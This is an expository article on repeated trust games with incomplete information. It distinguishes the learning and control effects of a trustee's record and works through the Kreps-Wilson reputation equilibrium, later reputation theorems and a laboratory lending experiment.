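# Learning and control effects of past behaviour in repeated games with incomplete information

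## The trust game and the two effects of past behaviour

Game theorists and sociologists study trust as a problem between two parties. The trustor decides whether to rely on the trustee. If she does, he either honours her trust or abuses it. If the two have dealt with each other before, the trustee has a record, which is the observed history of his past actions. A good record usually makes the trustor more willing to rely on him again.

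The trustee's past behaviour might affect the trustor's decision for two reasons. It may change what she believes about the kind of trustee he is, which researchers call the learning effect. He may also behave well because she can reward or punish him in later dealings, which is the control effect. "Control" here covers only the discipline that comes from expected future dealings. A trustor who confuses the two effects can badly misjudge how long the good behaviour will last.

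### The game in a single round

In *Embedded Trust*, Buskens, Raub and van der Veer (2008) illustrate the problem with an eBay listing from July 2007. A seller offered a first edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* for 1,900 dollars. The buyer had to send the money first. The seller could then ship the book, which would leave both better off, or keep the money and try to sell the book again.

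The trust game reduces this situation to two moves. The trustor chooses whether to trust. If she does, the trustee chooses whether to honour or abuse her trust. Raub and Buskens (2008), in *Theory and Empirical Research in Analytical Sociology*, give these payoffs:

| What happens | Trustor receives | Trustee receives |
|---|---|---|
| She does not trust him | 10 | 10 |
| She trusts him and he honours it | 20 | 20 |
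| She trusts him and he abuses it | 0 | 40 |

Suppose both players know the whole table, care only about their own payoffs and play once. The trustee prefers 40 to 20, so he would abuse trust. The trustor can work this out, and since she prefers 10 to 0, she does not trust him. Both get 10, although each could have got 20. The payoffs are meant to include everything the players care about, so a trustee who would feel guilty about cheating would have different payoffs. The game also assumes that the trustee can always honour trust if he wants to, so it leaves out incompetence.

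A real buyer seldom knows the seller's payoffs. She has incomplete information, meaning that she does not know the seller's type and can only assign probabilities to it. A type is a lasting characteristic that the other player does not observe, such as what a player gains from cheating. Raub (2017), in *Rational Models*, models this with a device that the economist John Harsanyi introduced in the 1960s. Before the game starts, a chance move picks the trustee's type. With probability π he is trustworthy and honours trust even when nothing later depends on it, perhaps because he has absorbed norms that make cheating unpleasant. With probability 1 − π he has the payoffs in the table. He knows his type, but the trustor knows only π.

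Trusting gives the trustor 20 with probability π and 0 otherwise, so she expects 20π, while refusing gives her 10 for certain. She should trust if π is above 1/2 and refuse if it is below. In general, the threshold is what she would lose from abuse divided by the gap between her best and worst outcomes, which here is (10 − 0)/(20 − 0) = 1/2. If an abused trustor could recover 5, the threshold would fall to (10 − 5)/(20 − 5) = 1/3. The trustee's payoff of 40 from abusing trust doesn't enter this calculation, because the trustor only needs to know how likely abuse is.

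The trustee's types can also differ only in degree. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2019) studies a repeated trust game in which every type gains something from betrayal and the trustor does not know how much. The two-type version is enough to separate the learning and control effects.

### Learning from trustees who ignore the future

We can isolate learning by assuming that trustees act from fixed habit and never think about later rounds. A trustor can then use a trustee's record as evidence of the trustee's type. Bayes' rule gives the belief that a rational person should hold after seeing new evidence. The trustor multiplies the old probability of a type by the probability that this type would have behaved as observed, then divides by the overall probability of that behaviour to get the new probability.

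Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, applies the rule to sellers whose products work with a fixed probability, high for good sellers and low for bad ones. The same arithmetic fits the trust game. Say that trustees with a good habit honour trust nine times in ten, trustees with a bad habit honour it three times in ten, and the trustor gives a 0.3 probability to the good habit. The chance that this trustee will honour her trust is

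0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.48,

which is just below 1/2, so she refuses. Then she hears that he honoured someone else's trust last week. Her new probability for the good habit is

(0.3 × 0.9) / 0.48 ≈ 0.56,

and the chance that he will honour her own trust rises to about 0.64. Now she should trust him. If she had heard of five honoured rounds and no abuse, she would put the good habit at 0.99 and the chance of honoured trust at 0.89. One abuse alongside one honoured round would bring that chance down to about 0.39. (Without outside news she would have stayed at 0.48 for good. A trustor who refuses sees nothing, so she cannot learn from her own dealings.)

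Cabral's formula depends only on the numbers of successes and failures, not on their order or the number of rounds still to come. Over a long enough record, the belief converges to the truth. If the trustee has a fixed habit, a trustor should therefore rely on him as much in the last round as in the middle of the relationship, given the same record.

Many learning models are less demanding than Bayes' rule. Barrera and Buskens (2009), in *Third-Party Effects*, describe reinforcement learning, in which a trustor repeats what worked before and does less of what did not. But they note that these models, too, typically assume that people do not look ahead. Raub concludes that such models leave out control effects altogether.

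### Control when the type is already known

In the opposite case, the trustor has nothing to learn because she already knows that the trustee is an opportunist, someone who honours trust only when he benefits from doing so, counting the effect on future dealings. After each round, the relationship continues for another round with probability w and otherwise ends. A payoff one round away is therefore worth w times as much to him as the same payoff now, so w acts as his discount factor.

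Raub, who takes this model from the economist David Kreps, gives the trustor a simple, harsh rule. She trusts in the first round and keeps trusting as long as the trustee has always honoured her trust. After a single abuse, she never trusts him again. The rule is both a promise and a threat, and she doesn't have to announce either.

If the trustee always honours trust, he expects 20 + 20w + 20w² and so on, which adds up to 20/(1 − w). If he abuses trust now, he gets 40 at once and 10 in every later round, or 40 + 10w/(1 − w) in all. Honouring is at least as good for him when

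20/(1 − w) ≥ 40 + 10w/(1 − w).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − w gives 20 ≥ 40 − 30w, and so

w ≥ (40 − 20)/(40 − 10) = 2/3.

The numerator is what the trustee gains today by abusing trust instead of honouring it. The denominator is the difference between his payoff from abusing trust and his payoff when nobody trusts him. At w = 2/3, the relationship lasts three rounds on average, and he expects 60 whether he honours trust or abuses it. At w = 0.9, he expects 200 from honouring trust and 130 from abusing it, so he honours it. At w = 0.5, he expects 40 from honouring trust and 50 from abusing it, so he abuses it.

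The threat is credible, which in game theory means that the trustor would want to carry it out if the trustee cheated. Once he has cheated, she expects him to cheat again, so refusing to trust him is her best reply. As long as w is high enough, she never has to carry out the threat, because he has no reason to cheat.

This result has two limits. First, meeting the condition makes lasting trust possible but doesn't guarantee it, because a pair who never trust each other are also in equilibrium, since neither can gain by changing course alone. Raub therefore predicts only that people honour trust more often when the future matters more and when they gain less by cheating. Second, the future must be open-ended. If both players know which round is the last, the opportunist would cheat in it, so she will refuse to trust him there. Nothing he does in the round before can change that, so he would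 cheat in that round too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

In this model the trustor learns nothing about the trustee from a clean record, because she knew his type from the start. She uses the record to tell whether her promise or her threat now applies. This is clearer in Cabral's version with noise, where buyers see only whether a product works, and even a careful seller's product sometimes fails. To keep the seller careful, buyers have to stop buying for a while after a failure. In equilibrium they know that he took care and was unlucky, so they have learned nothing bad about him. They punish him anyway, because a seller who never faced punishment would stop taking care.

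### Why both effects go by the name "reputation"

A seller's reputation can mean what he would lose by cheating, as when people say he protects it, or what others believe him to be, as when they say he has a reputation for honesty. In everyday life the two usually go together, and they look alike from the outside because in both cases the seller behaves well and customers come back.

The research literature also uses "reputation" ambiguously. Cabral writes that the word has covered two "very different mechanisms". He would use "trust" where people expect someone "to do something" because dealings repeat, and "reputation" where they believe him "to be something". On the web page for a planned book, *The Economics of Reputation and Trust*, he still leaves open whether the standard model is that of Kreps, Milgrom, Roberts and Wilson, which is based on beliefs about types, or that of Klein and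 Leffler, which is based on the loss of repeat business. Barrera and Buskens find the same split in the work they build on, so they use the word as little as possible. Kreps and Wilson used it for something close to learning, and Raub and Weesie for something closer to control.

Buskens and Raub (2002), in *Embedded trust*, gave the two mechanisms the labels that later work adopted. They argued that earlier research had often left the mechanisms implicit or discussed only one, and they wanted researchers to study both at once. The distinction predates that paper. Raub credits his own 1997 article and points to a similar discussion by Yamagishi and Yamagishi in 1994. Buskens and Weesie (2000) had also described a car buyer who learns from a dealer's past and controls him through the prospect of further purchases.

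### Own dealings and third parties

Buskens and Raub also separated two levels at which each mechanism can work. A trustor may rely on her own relationship with the trustee, which they call the dyadic level, or on other people who deal with him, the network level. Crossing the levels with the mechanisms gives four cells:

| | The trustor's own dealings with the trustee | Dealings that involve third parties |
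|---|---|---|
| **Learning** | She remembers how he treated her earlier | Others tell her how he treated them |
| **Control** | She can trust him again or refuse him | She can tell others, who may then trust or refuse him |

In the right-hand column, the direction of the information matters. A trustor learns from what others tell her and controls the trustee through what she can tell others. If she hears everything but passes nothing on, she has plenty of network learning but no network control.

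Third parties can replace a lasting relationship entirely. Raub describes a trustee who meets a different trustor in every round, so none of them can punish him personally. If each new trustor reliably knows what happened before, the trustors can jointly follow the rule that a single trustor followed above, and the condition is still w ≥ 2/3. Reliable information is a strong assumption, however, because reporting takes effort and mostly benefits strangers, so people may not bother. A buyer may even have reason to mislead others who compete for the same supplier.

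The evidence is stronger for some effects in the table than for others. Volker, Buskens and Raub (2025), in *Network Control Effects on Trust*, report consistent support for both kinds of learning and for control through a trustor's own dealings. Earlier results on control through third parties were ambiguous. When they reanalysed the available experiments together, they found strong overall support for this kind of control, mainly from studies in which the same two people did not also meet repeatedly. The support was weaker and less consistent in studies where the same two people did meet repeatedly.

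### The same record from either effect

Suppose a trustee has honoured trust ten times out of ten. A trustworthy type would produce this record. So would an opportunist with w = 0.9, who compares 200 with 130 and behaves himself every time. Game theorists call this pooling: different types behave alike, so their behaviour does not tell them apart. If the trustor began with a 0.3 probability that he is trustworthy, Bayes' rule gives her

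(0.3 × 1) / (0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 1) = 0.3.

She has learned nothing about his type from ten rounds in which he honoured her trust, and she would learn nothing from a hundred. She was still right to trust him in each round, because both types were going to honour her trust.

The trustee then announces that he is leaving and that the next round will be the last. An opportunist now has no reason not to abuse trust, so the chance of honoured trust is only the 0.3 the trustor started with. That is below 1/2, so she should refuse to trust him even though he has never let her down. The trustor who faced fixed habits would put the chance at about 0.9 after ten honoured rounds, and the news of his departure would not change that.

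Weaker checking has a similar effect. The 2/3 condition assumes that the trustor notices every abuse. If she discovers an abuse only half the time, and keeps trusting when she discovers nothing, the same comparison of payoffs raises the required w to 4/5. An opportunist with w = 0.75 therefore honours trust under full observation but abuses it under weaker checking, while a trustworthy type behaves the same in both cases.

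Conversely, a newcomer with no record may be a safe partner if he has a long and visible future ahead of him, but a trustor who looked only at records would turn him away.

Raub concedes that in much of the empirical literature one can seldom determine whether learning, control or a mixture of the two explains the result. A firm that has bought from one supplier for years, for example, has a long record to go on and probably expects to keep buying there, so past and future vary together. To separate the effects, researchers need cases in which one varies while the other stays fixed. Buskens and Weesie constructed such cases. According to Raub's summary of their study, 125 students chose between pairs of imaginary used-car dealers. The descriptions varied how satisfied the buyer had been with earlier purchases, which bears on learning, and whether the buyer expected to move, which bears on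 control. The choices were hypothetical, so the students lost nothing by choosing badly. Buskens, Raub and van der Veer (2010), in *Trust in triads*, later separated the effects with real money at stake.

This analysis assumes that a trustee's type stays fixed when incentives change, which may be too simple for people. *Do reputation systems undermine trust* cites research in which people who had worked under contracts or tangible sanctions became less trustworthy after these were removed than people who had never had them. In the article's own experiments, which simulated an online market, reputation systems could instead strengthen trustworthiness in general. If these findings hold, a period under control can change the disposition that a trustor is trying to learn about, for worse or for better.

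The two effects interact when the trustee knows that the trustor is learning. An opportunistic trustee gains if the trustor believes he is trustworthy, so the prospect of future rounds gives him a reason to shape the record she learns from. This can keep him honest for a while even when both players know which round is the last, which would be impossible if she knew his type.

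## Fifteen rounds with a trustee of unknown type

Suppose a trustor and a trustee know that they will interact exactly fifteen times. If the trustor also knows that the trustee is an opportunist, reasoning back from the last round rules out any trust. Each gets 15 × 10 = 150, although each would have got 300 if the trustor had placed trust and the trustee had honoured it in every round.

Game theorists call this reasoning backward induction. It is valid, but it leads to odd advice about long relationships. The attempt to fix this problem produced the standard model of how learning and control interact.

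### The chain store paradox

The economist Reinhard Selten made the problem famous in 1978 with a game about a chain store that has a branch in each of twenty towns. In one town after another, a local competitor decides whether to enter the market. If he stays out, he earns 1 and the chain earns 5. If he enters, the chain can share the market, which gives each of them 2, or start a price war, which gives both nothing.

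In the twentieth town the chain has no later competitors to deter, so it shares the market, and the last competitor enters whatever happened earlier. A price war in the nineteenth town would therefore deter nobody. The same reasoning applies to every earlier town, so the chain shares all the markets and earns 20 × 2 = 40. Most people would rather fight early to deter the remaining competitors. If the competitors believed that the chain would fight everywhere except in the last three towns, it would earn 17 × 5 + 3 × 2 = 91.

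Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 9* of an MIT course, considers a chain facing a thousand competitors, where the first hundred entered and the chain fought them all. Backward induction still implies, strangely, that competitor 101 should enter, although its prediction that the chain won't fight has failed a hundred times in a row.

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, trace the problem to the assumption that the competitors know the chain's payoffs for certain. In practice they may not know its costs, or may suspect that its owner enjoys fighting. So Kreps and Wilson added a small probability that the chain gains from fighting even in the short run. Paul Milgrom and John Roberts published a related analysis in the same issue of the journal, and all four wrote a joint paper on the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate. Mailath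 (2007), in *Reputation Effects*, summarises the joint paper's result. Each player thinks there is some probability that the other is a mechanical type who cooperates at first and then copies his opponent's last move. However small that probability is, rational players cooperate in almost every round if there are enough rounds.

The trust game shows why such a small doubt matters. Suppose the trustor gives a 5% probability to the trustworthy type, and opportunists follow Selten's logic and abuse trust at the first opportunity. Then a single honoured round would prove the trustee trustworthy, and the trustor would trust him in every later round. An opportunist who honoured trust in round 1 could therefore collect 20 in each of the first fourteen rounds and 40 by abusing trust in the last, or 320 in all. If he abused trust at once, he would get 40 + 14 × 10 = 180. He would do better to imitate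 the trustworthy type, so immediate abuse cannot be part of an equilibrium.

### Solving the game from the end

Finding out what happens instead requires a solution concept that covers beliefs as well as actions. *Sequential Equilibria* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) introduced one. In a sequential equilibrium, a player who has to choose always holds some belief about what has happened so far, and those beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. Each player's strategy must also be the best one from every point onwards, including points that the players never expect to reach. This excludes empty threats. For example, a chain's threat to fight in the twentieth town, which it never has to carry out because nobody enters, can be part of a Nash equilibrium but not of a sequential one.

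The trust game has the same payoffs as before. Each player gets 20 if she trusts him and he honours her trust, and 10 if she refuses to trust him. If he abuses her trust, he gets 40 and she gets nothing. Both players care about their total payoff over all rounds. Let *n* be the number of rounds left, including the current one, and let *p* be her current belief that he is trustworthy.

The last round (*n* = 1) is the single-round game again, so she trusts if *p* is at least 1/2.

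With two rounds left, an opportunist gets 40 + 10 = 50 if he abuses trust now. If *p* is already 1/2 or more, he can honour trust now, leave her belief unchanged and abuse her trust in the last round for a total of 20 + 40 = 60, so he honours trust now.

If *p* is below 1/2, an opportunist must mix in equilibrium, which means that he honours trust with some probability strictly between 0 and 1. If opportunists were certain to honour trust, seeing it honoured would not raise the trustor's belief, and she would not trust in the last round. The opportunist would then get 20 + 10 = 30, less than he would get by abusing trust. If opportunists were certain to abuse trust, one who honoured it would convince her that he was trustworthy and get 60, so he would do better to honour it.

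That probability must raise her belief to exactly 1/2 when he honours trust. By Bayes' rule, her new belief equals *p* divided by the overall chance that he honours trust, because a trustworthy trustee always does. The overall chance must then be 2*p*. With two rounds left, she trusts if 2*p* is at least 1/2, that is, if *p* is at least 1/4.

The same step works for any number of rounds. When the opportunist mixes with *n* rounds left, an honoured round raises the trustor's belief to (1/2)^(*n*−1), the level she will require in the next round. The overall chance that trust is honoured is then *p* × 2^(*n*−1), which reaches 1/2 exactly when *p* reaches (1/2)^*n*, so each additional round halves the belief she needs.

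The opportunist must also be willing to mix, which he is only if both actions pay the same. After he has honoured trust in this phase, her belief sits exactly at her threshold, so she is indifferent too and can trust him with some probability *x*. If he abuses trust now, he gets 40 and then 10 in the next round. If he honours it, he gets 20 now and then a chance *x* of taking 40 in the next round, with 10 otherwise. All later rounds are worth 10 to him either way. So

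40 + 10 = 20 + 40*x* + 10(1 − *x*),

which gives *x* = 2/3. This is the same number as the smallest continuation probability that kept a known opportunist honest in an open-ended relationship, and for the same reason. He weighs 20 gained today against 30 at stake tomorrow.

The whole equilibrium looks like this:

- The trustor trusts if *p* is above (1/2)^*n* and refuses if it is below. When an honoured round has just brought her belief exactly to the threshold, she trusts with probability 2/3.
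- The opportunist honours trust for certain if *p* is at least (1/2)^(*n*−1). Below that level he honours it with probability *p*(2^(*n*−1) − 1)/(1 − *p*).
- After any abuse, she knows that he is an opportunist and never trusts him again.

The trustor also never trusts the trustee again after a refusal in the mixing phase. She learns nothing about his type from a round in which she doesn't trust him, while the belief she needs in order to trust him doubles, so her belief is too low from then on.

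The thresholds are those that Kreps and Wilson found for the chain store, with their payoff parameter set to 1/2. They add that their equilibrium does not change if the chain meets one competitor repeatedly instead of many in turn, and the same is true of the trust game. Even a trustor with a long relationship ahead of her gains nothing by trusting once just to see what happens, because if the trustee honours her trust in the mixing phase, her belief only moves to a point where trusting and refusing have the same expected payoff.

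Kreps and Wilson also show that the equilibrium path is essentially unique, provided that beliefs are "plausible", meaning that fighting never makes the chain look weaker. Without that condition they can construct an equilibrium in which a tough chain gives way because the next competitor would take a fight as a sign of weakness.

### A prior of 5%

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the relationship lasts fifteen rounds and the trustor initially believes there is a 5% chance that the trustee is trustworthy. Out of 1,000 such trustees, 50 would be trustworthy and 950 would be opportunists. The last column shows how many have never abused trust, assuming their trustors trust them in every round.

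| Round | Rounds left (*n*) | Her belief before the round | Probability that she trusts | Probability that an opportunist honours trust | Clean records after the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 15 to 6 | 5% | 1 | 1 | 1,000 |
| 11 | 5 | 5% | 1 | 15/19 ≈ 0.79 | 800 |
| 12 | 4 | 6.25% | 2/3 | 7/15 ≈ 0.47 | 400 |
| 13 | 3 | 12.5% | 2/3 | 3/7 ≈ 0.43 | 200 |
| 14 | 2 | 25% | 2/3 | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 | 100 |
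| 15 | 1 | 50% | 2/3 | 0 | 50 |

In round 10 there are six rounds left, and her 5% belief is above the threshold of (1/2)^5 = 3.125%, so the opportunists still honour trust for certain. In round 11 the threshold rises to (1/2)^4 = 6.25%, which is more than 5%, so they begin to mix, and 200 of them abuse trust. The 800 remaining trustees include all 50 trustworthy ones, so her belief rises to 50/800 = 6.25%. It then doubles after each honoured round, because half of the remaining trustees drop out.

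The first ten rounds are pure pooling and account for most of the relationship's value. Both an opportunist and the trustor gain from her uncertainty about his type. Over the fifteen rounds, he expects 280 and she expects 256, whereas each would expect 150 if she knew his type.

Even a trustworthy trustee who has never let the trustor down faces a one-in-three chance that she refuses to trust him in round 12, and the same chance in each later round if she has trusted him until then. The chance that she trusts him in all fifteen rounds is (2/3)^4, or about 20%.

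Adding rounds lengthens only the pooling phase. With 1,000 rounds and the same prior, the opportunists would honour trust in the first 995. With five rounds they would mix from the start, and with four the trustor would never trust, because the 5% prior is below the 6.25% she would need. Kreps and Wilson point out that even a one-in-a-thousand chance of a tough chain keeps competitors out while more than ten are still to come.

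It is strange to expect people to mix in exact proportions. *An experimental study of the repeated trust game with incomplete information* let participants choose their mixing probabilities explicitly and used a robot to play the trustworthy type.

### An observer with the wrong model of opportunists

Now consider an outside observer who sees the first ten rounds. The observer starts from the same 5% and applies Bayes' rule correctly, but assumes that an opportunist abuses trust half the time. On that assumption, an opportunist would produce ten honoured rounds with a probability of only 1/1,024. The observer's belief that the trustee is trustworthy becomes

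0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95/1,024) ≈ 0.98.

The trustor in the equilibrium has seen the same ten rounds and still believes 5%.

With five rounds left, the disagreement has little practical effect, since both would advise trusting in round 11. But suppose both players unexpectedly learn after round 10 that round 11 will be the last. The observer would put the chance that the trustee honours trust at about 99%. The true chance is 5%, because all 950 opportunists are still among the 1,000 trustees with clean records. A trustor who followed the observer's advice would expect a payoff of almost 20 but get 1 on average, and she would have got 10 by refusing.

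In odds form, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds of the trustworthy type by 1/*h* for each honoured round, where *h* is the probability that an opportunist would have honoured trust in that round. The observer mistakenly used *h* = 1/2 throughout, although *h* depends on what the opportunist stood to lose. In the first ten rounds he stood to lose so much that *h* was 1, and those rounds left the odds unchanged. Strong control therefore makes a record uninformative. The honoured rounds from 11 to 14 were stronger evidence than the first ten, because by then many opportunists preferred to take the money.

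To learn a trustee's type, an evaluator should therefore consider how tempting abuse was in each recorded round and how much the trustee still stood to gain from being trusted in later rounds. The length of the record is a poor measure of either.

### Trustees who fail to imitate

This conclusion depends on opportunists who can imitate a trustworthy trustee perfectly and see why they should. People may fail at either.

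Suppose that opportunists intend to honour trust in the early rounds but lack self-control and give in to temptation one time in ten. Ten honoured rounds would then raise the belief from 5% to 0.05/(0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9^10), or about 13%, and it would take 28 to reach 50%. A long record becomes informative again, but much more slowly than the observer supposed. If the opportunists slipped only one time in a hundred, ten honoured rounds would barely change the belief.

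Impatience has a more drastic effect. If the trustee's discount factor *w* is below 2/3, he never gains by waiting, however many rounds remain, and he abuses trust at the first opportunity. A single honoured round would then show that the trustee is trustworthy, but a trustor with a prior of 5% would never trust him, so she would never find out. Kreps and Wilson report a similar break in the chain store game when the chain discounts the future heavily. Above 2/3 the equilibrium keeps its form, except that the trustor must trust more often in the mixing phase to make up for the trustee's impatience. She trusts with probability 2/(3*w*), which is about 0.74 at *w* = 0.9.

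The result also requires the trustor to think it possible that the trustee is a type who would honour trust in the last round. If she is sure that every type would abuse it then, she refuses to trust him in that round whatever his record, and Selten's argument applies as before. In Pei's trust game, which is open-ended, a patient trustee can win trust even though every type gains from betrayal. The trustor's uncertainty affects the best payoff he can reach only through the smallest gain from betrayal that she thinks possible.

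Adding the wrong kind of committed type has no effect. Wolitzky notes, for example, that Selten's conclusion would still hold if there were a small chance that the chain always shares the market. But Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin proved in 1986 that suitably chosen types can support a wide range of outcomes in long finite games. This is a weakness of the 1982 models, because a theorist who is free to choose the committed type can also determine much of the result.

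The uncertainty can nevertheless be very slight. Kreps and Wilson credit Milgrom with the observation that the chain fights even if every competitor knows it is weak, as long as each is unsure whether the others know, because it still has a reputation to keep up among them.

### When no round is known to be the last

The late rounds in the example were informative because both players knew when the game would end. If the probability of another round never falls, there is no such informative phase. An opportunist for whom *w* is at least 2/3 can keep honouring trust for as long as the relationship lasts, and the trustor's belief about the trustee's type can stay at 5% throughout.

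Mailath gives an example of this with a firm that chooses high or low effort while a customer chooses between an expensive and a cheap product. High effort lowers the firm's earnings by 1, but the firm would still choose it if that led customers to buy the expensive product. With low effort, the firm earns 3 if the customer buys the expensive product and 1 if the customer buys the cheap one; with high effort, it earns 2 and 0. Customers want the expensive product only if they think the probability of high effort is at least 1/2. Most firms are ordinary, but a few always choose high effort and a few always choose low effort.

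In one equilibrium, ordinary firms work hard in every period because customers would otherwise switch to the cheap product for good. After the first period of high effort, customers know that they are not dealing with a firm that always shirks. If 10% of firms always shirk and 10% always work hard, the probability they assign to the hard-working type rises from 10% to 11.1% and then stays there.

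This is only one of many equilibria. When types are known, an open-ended future also allows equilibria in which customers never buy the expensive product. Levine and Fudenberg (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved that a small chance of a committed type rules out such bad outcomes for a patient firm. Their theorem concerns what they call the Stackelberg strategy, the action to which a player would most like to commit publicly, which for the firm is high effort.

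The theorem requires one long-lived player who faces a succession of opponents. Each opponent plays once, sees all past actions and does what is best for herself in that round. She must also give positive probability to the long-lived player being a type who always plays the Stackelberg strategy. In every Nash equilibrium, the long-lived player's average payoff is then at least close to what he would get by publicly committing to that strategy, and any shortfall vanishes as his discount factor approaches 1.

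The proof limits how many customers can buy the cheap product from a firm that always works hard. Suppose customers begin with a 5% belief in the hard-working type. A customer buys the cheap product only if she puts the chance of high effort at 1/2 or less. If the firm works hard anyway, Bayes' rule at least doubles the belief in the hard-working type. The belief can go from 5% to 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%, but it cannot double a fifth time. At most four customers therefore buy the cheap product, however long the firm stays in business. In the worst case these are the first four, and the firm averages 2*w*^4. In equilibrium the firm must do at least this well, because it could choose to always work hard. This guarantee is 1.92 at *w* = 0.99 but only 1.31 at *w* = 0.9, so it is much weaker for an impatient firm.

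The bound concerns payoffs and can hold even if customers never learn the firm's type. Wolitzky stresses that constant high effort convinces customers that the firm will exert high effort, but not necessarily that it is committed to doing so. Once they expect high effort, seeing it no longer surprises them, and their belief about the firm's type can stop changing.

Two of the conditions matter a great deal for trust: the firm makes its effort whichever product the customer picks, and customers therefore always see something. In the trust game, a trustor who refuses never finds out what the trustee would have done. If every trustor in turn refuses because she thinks he would abuse her trust, they are in a Nash equilibrium, and no evidence ever arises to change their beliefs. Levine and Fudenberg state that their result must be modified for games of this kind.

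The theorem also requires opponents who play only once. A patient trustor who stays for the whole relationship must worry about what the trustee will do after she begins to rely on him. She might suspect that he will behave well only until then, and according to Wolitzky, his good behaviour need not remove that suspicion, however long it lasts.

The bound can also fail when the end is uncertain. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) examines games in which the players' own actions may end the relationship for good. The relationship may then end, on average, before the long-lived player has got through the surprises. Little can be said about whether a reputation forms without strong assumptions about how exits occur. The end may also be uncertain for only one side. An opportunist who privately learns that a round is the last will abuse trust in that round, and the trustor cannot foresee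 this from a clean record.

### When the trustor sees actions only through noise

So far the trustor has seen every action correctly and at no cost. Now suppose that customers see only the quality of a meal, which is good nine times in ten when the cook makes an effort and five times in ten when he does not.

If customers know the cook's type, noise lowers the payoff he can achieve, because they must sometimes punish him for bad luck. By Mailath's formula, the best long-run average for a patient cook with the payoffs above is 2 − (1 − 0.9)/(0.9 − 0.5) = 1.75. In 1992 Fudenberg and Levine extended their bound to noisy observation. If the results are enough to distinguish different actions in the long run, a small chance of a hard-working type again guarantees a patient cook almost 2. Uncertainty about his type therefore helps him more when observation is poor.

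It does not last, however. In a result that appeared in final form in 2004, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, proved that an opportunist cannot keep up such a reputation for ever. Their main theorem covers a long-lived player who faces short-lived opponents in an endless series of rounds, and it rests on these assumptions:

- Every observable result can follow from every action, so that no single result proves anything.
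- Over many rounds, the frequencies of the results reveal which action the player has been taking.
- The opponents have a single best response to the committed type's action, and the two actions together are not an equilibrium of the one-round game. Typically, an ordinary player could gain by deviating from the committed type's action if the future did not matter.

If the player is ordinary, then in every Nash equilibrium his opponents' belief that he is the committed type falls to zero in the long run, with probability 1.

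The reason is that a good reputation eventually makes small betrayals almost free. Suppose a customer is 99% sure that the cook makes an effort tonight, and the meal is bad. The chance that he shirked is

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.1) ≈ 0.05,

so she blames bad luck with a probability of 95%. The cook can see this too, and now and then he takes an evening off. If he does so often enough to profit from it, the bad meals slowly accumulate, and after enough of them customers know what he is. If he never did it, customers would have no reason to react to a bad meal, and then he would have no reason to make an effort.

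Cripps and colleagues call the noise critical to their result. When everyone sees every action, a single lapse would expose an opportunist and bring immediate punishment, so he can keep pooling with the committed type indefinitely. With noise, the types must eventually separate. Noise weakens the evidence from any one round but makes a very long record more revealing than a perfectly observed one could be.

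The theorem gives no practical estimate of how long this takes. It holds the cook's patience fixed and describes the distant future, whereas the payoff bound applies to his average payoff from the start of the game, in which early rounds count most. Both results can hold in the same game. A very patient opportunist may keep his reputation for most of the time that matters to him, and a relationship of ordinary length may end before there is enough evidence to identify him.

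Reputations can last if something keeps restoring the uncertainty. Mailath and Samuelson (2013), in *Reputations in Repeated Games*, discuss the possibility that types change. A restaurant may get a new owner without its customers noticing, so they can never be certain about even a well-known cook. Another possibility is limited memory. Wolitzky describes a 2014 model by Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz in which trustors see only the last few rounds and a trustee gains more by exploiting a partner who trusts him more. After each betrayal, trust recovers step by step as more rounds pass. Once trustors can no longer see any betrayal, the opportunist always betrays again.

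## Laboratory games with a known share of trustworthy players

The equilibrium in the fifteen-round example depends on the probability that the trustor initially assigns to the trustee being trustworthy. Nobody knows this probability outside a laboratory, but experimenters can set it. They can pay some trustees to honour trust, or replace them with a computer program, and tell everyone how common these trustees are. They can then use the theory to predict when trust will begin to fail.

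### A lending game over eight rounds

In *Experimental Tests of a Sequential Equilibrium Reputation Model*, Camerer and Weigelt (1988) tested the model with a lending game. In each of eight rounds, a lender decided whether to lend, and a borrower who received a loan then repaid or defaulted. The borrower stayed for all eight rounds and faced a series of lenders, each of whom knew everything he had done so far. Most borrowers earned more in a round by defaulting, but there was a small, known probability that the borrower earned more by repaying.

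| What happens | Lender | Ordinary borrower | Honest borrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| No loan | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Loan, repaid | 40 | 60 | 60 |
| Loan, default | −100 | 150 | 0 |

A lender who expects no further dealings should lend if the chance of repayment is at least (10 + 100)/(40 + 100) = 11/14, or about 0.79. The fifteen-round example had a threshold of 1/2, and each additional round halved the belief the trustor needed. Here each additional round lowers the required belief only to 11/14 of its previous value, so doubt about the borrower's type supports fewer rounds of lending.

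Suppose one borrower in three is honest. The second and third columns below show the equilibrium for a borrower who has repaid every loan so far. The last two columns show what changes if lenders add 0.17 to the probability that he is honest.

| Round | Lender lends | Ordinary borrower repays | Lender lends, with 0.17 added | Ordinary borrower repays, with 0.17 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
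| 4 | 1 | 0.81 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.64 | 0.65 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 7 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.64 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |

The subjects played the eight-round game many times. Lenders came to lend nearly always in the early rounds and rarely in rounds 7 and 8. Ordinary borrowers seldom defaulted early but usually defaulted on any loan they received in the last two rounds. Both patterns became clearer with experience. The main discrepancy was that borrowers repaid more often, and later in the game, than the equilibrium predicted.

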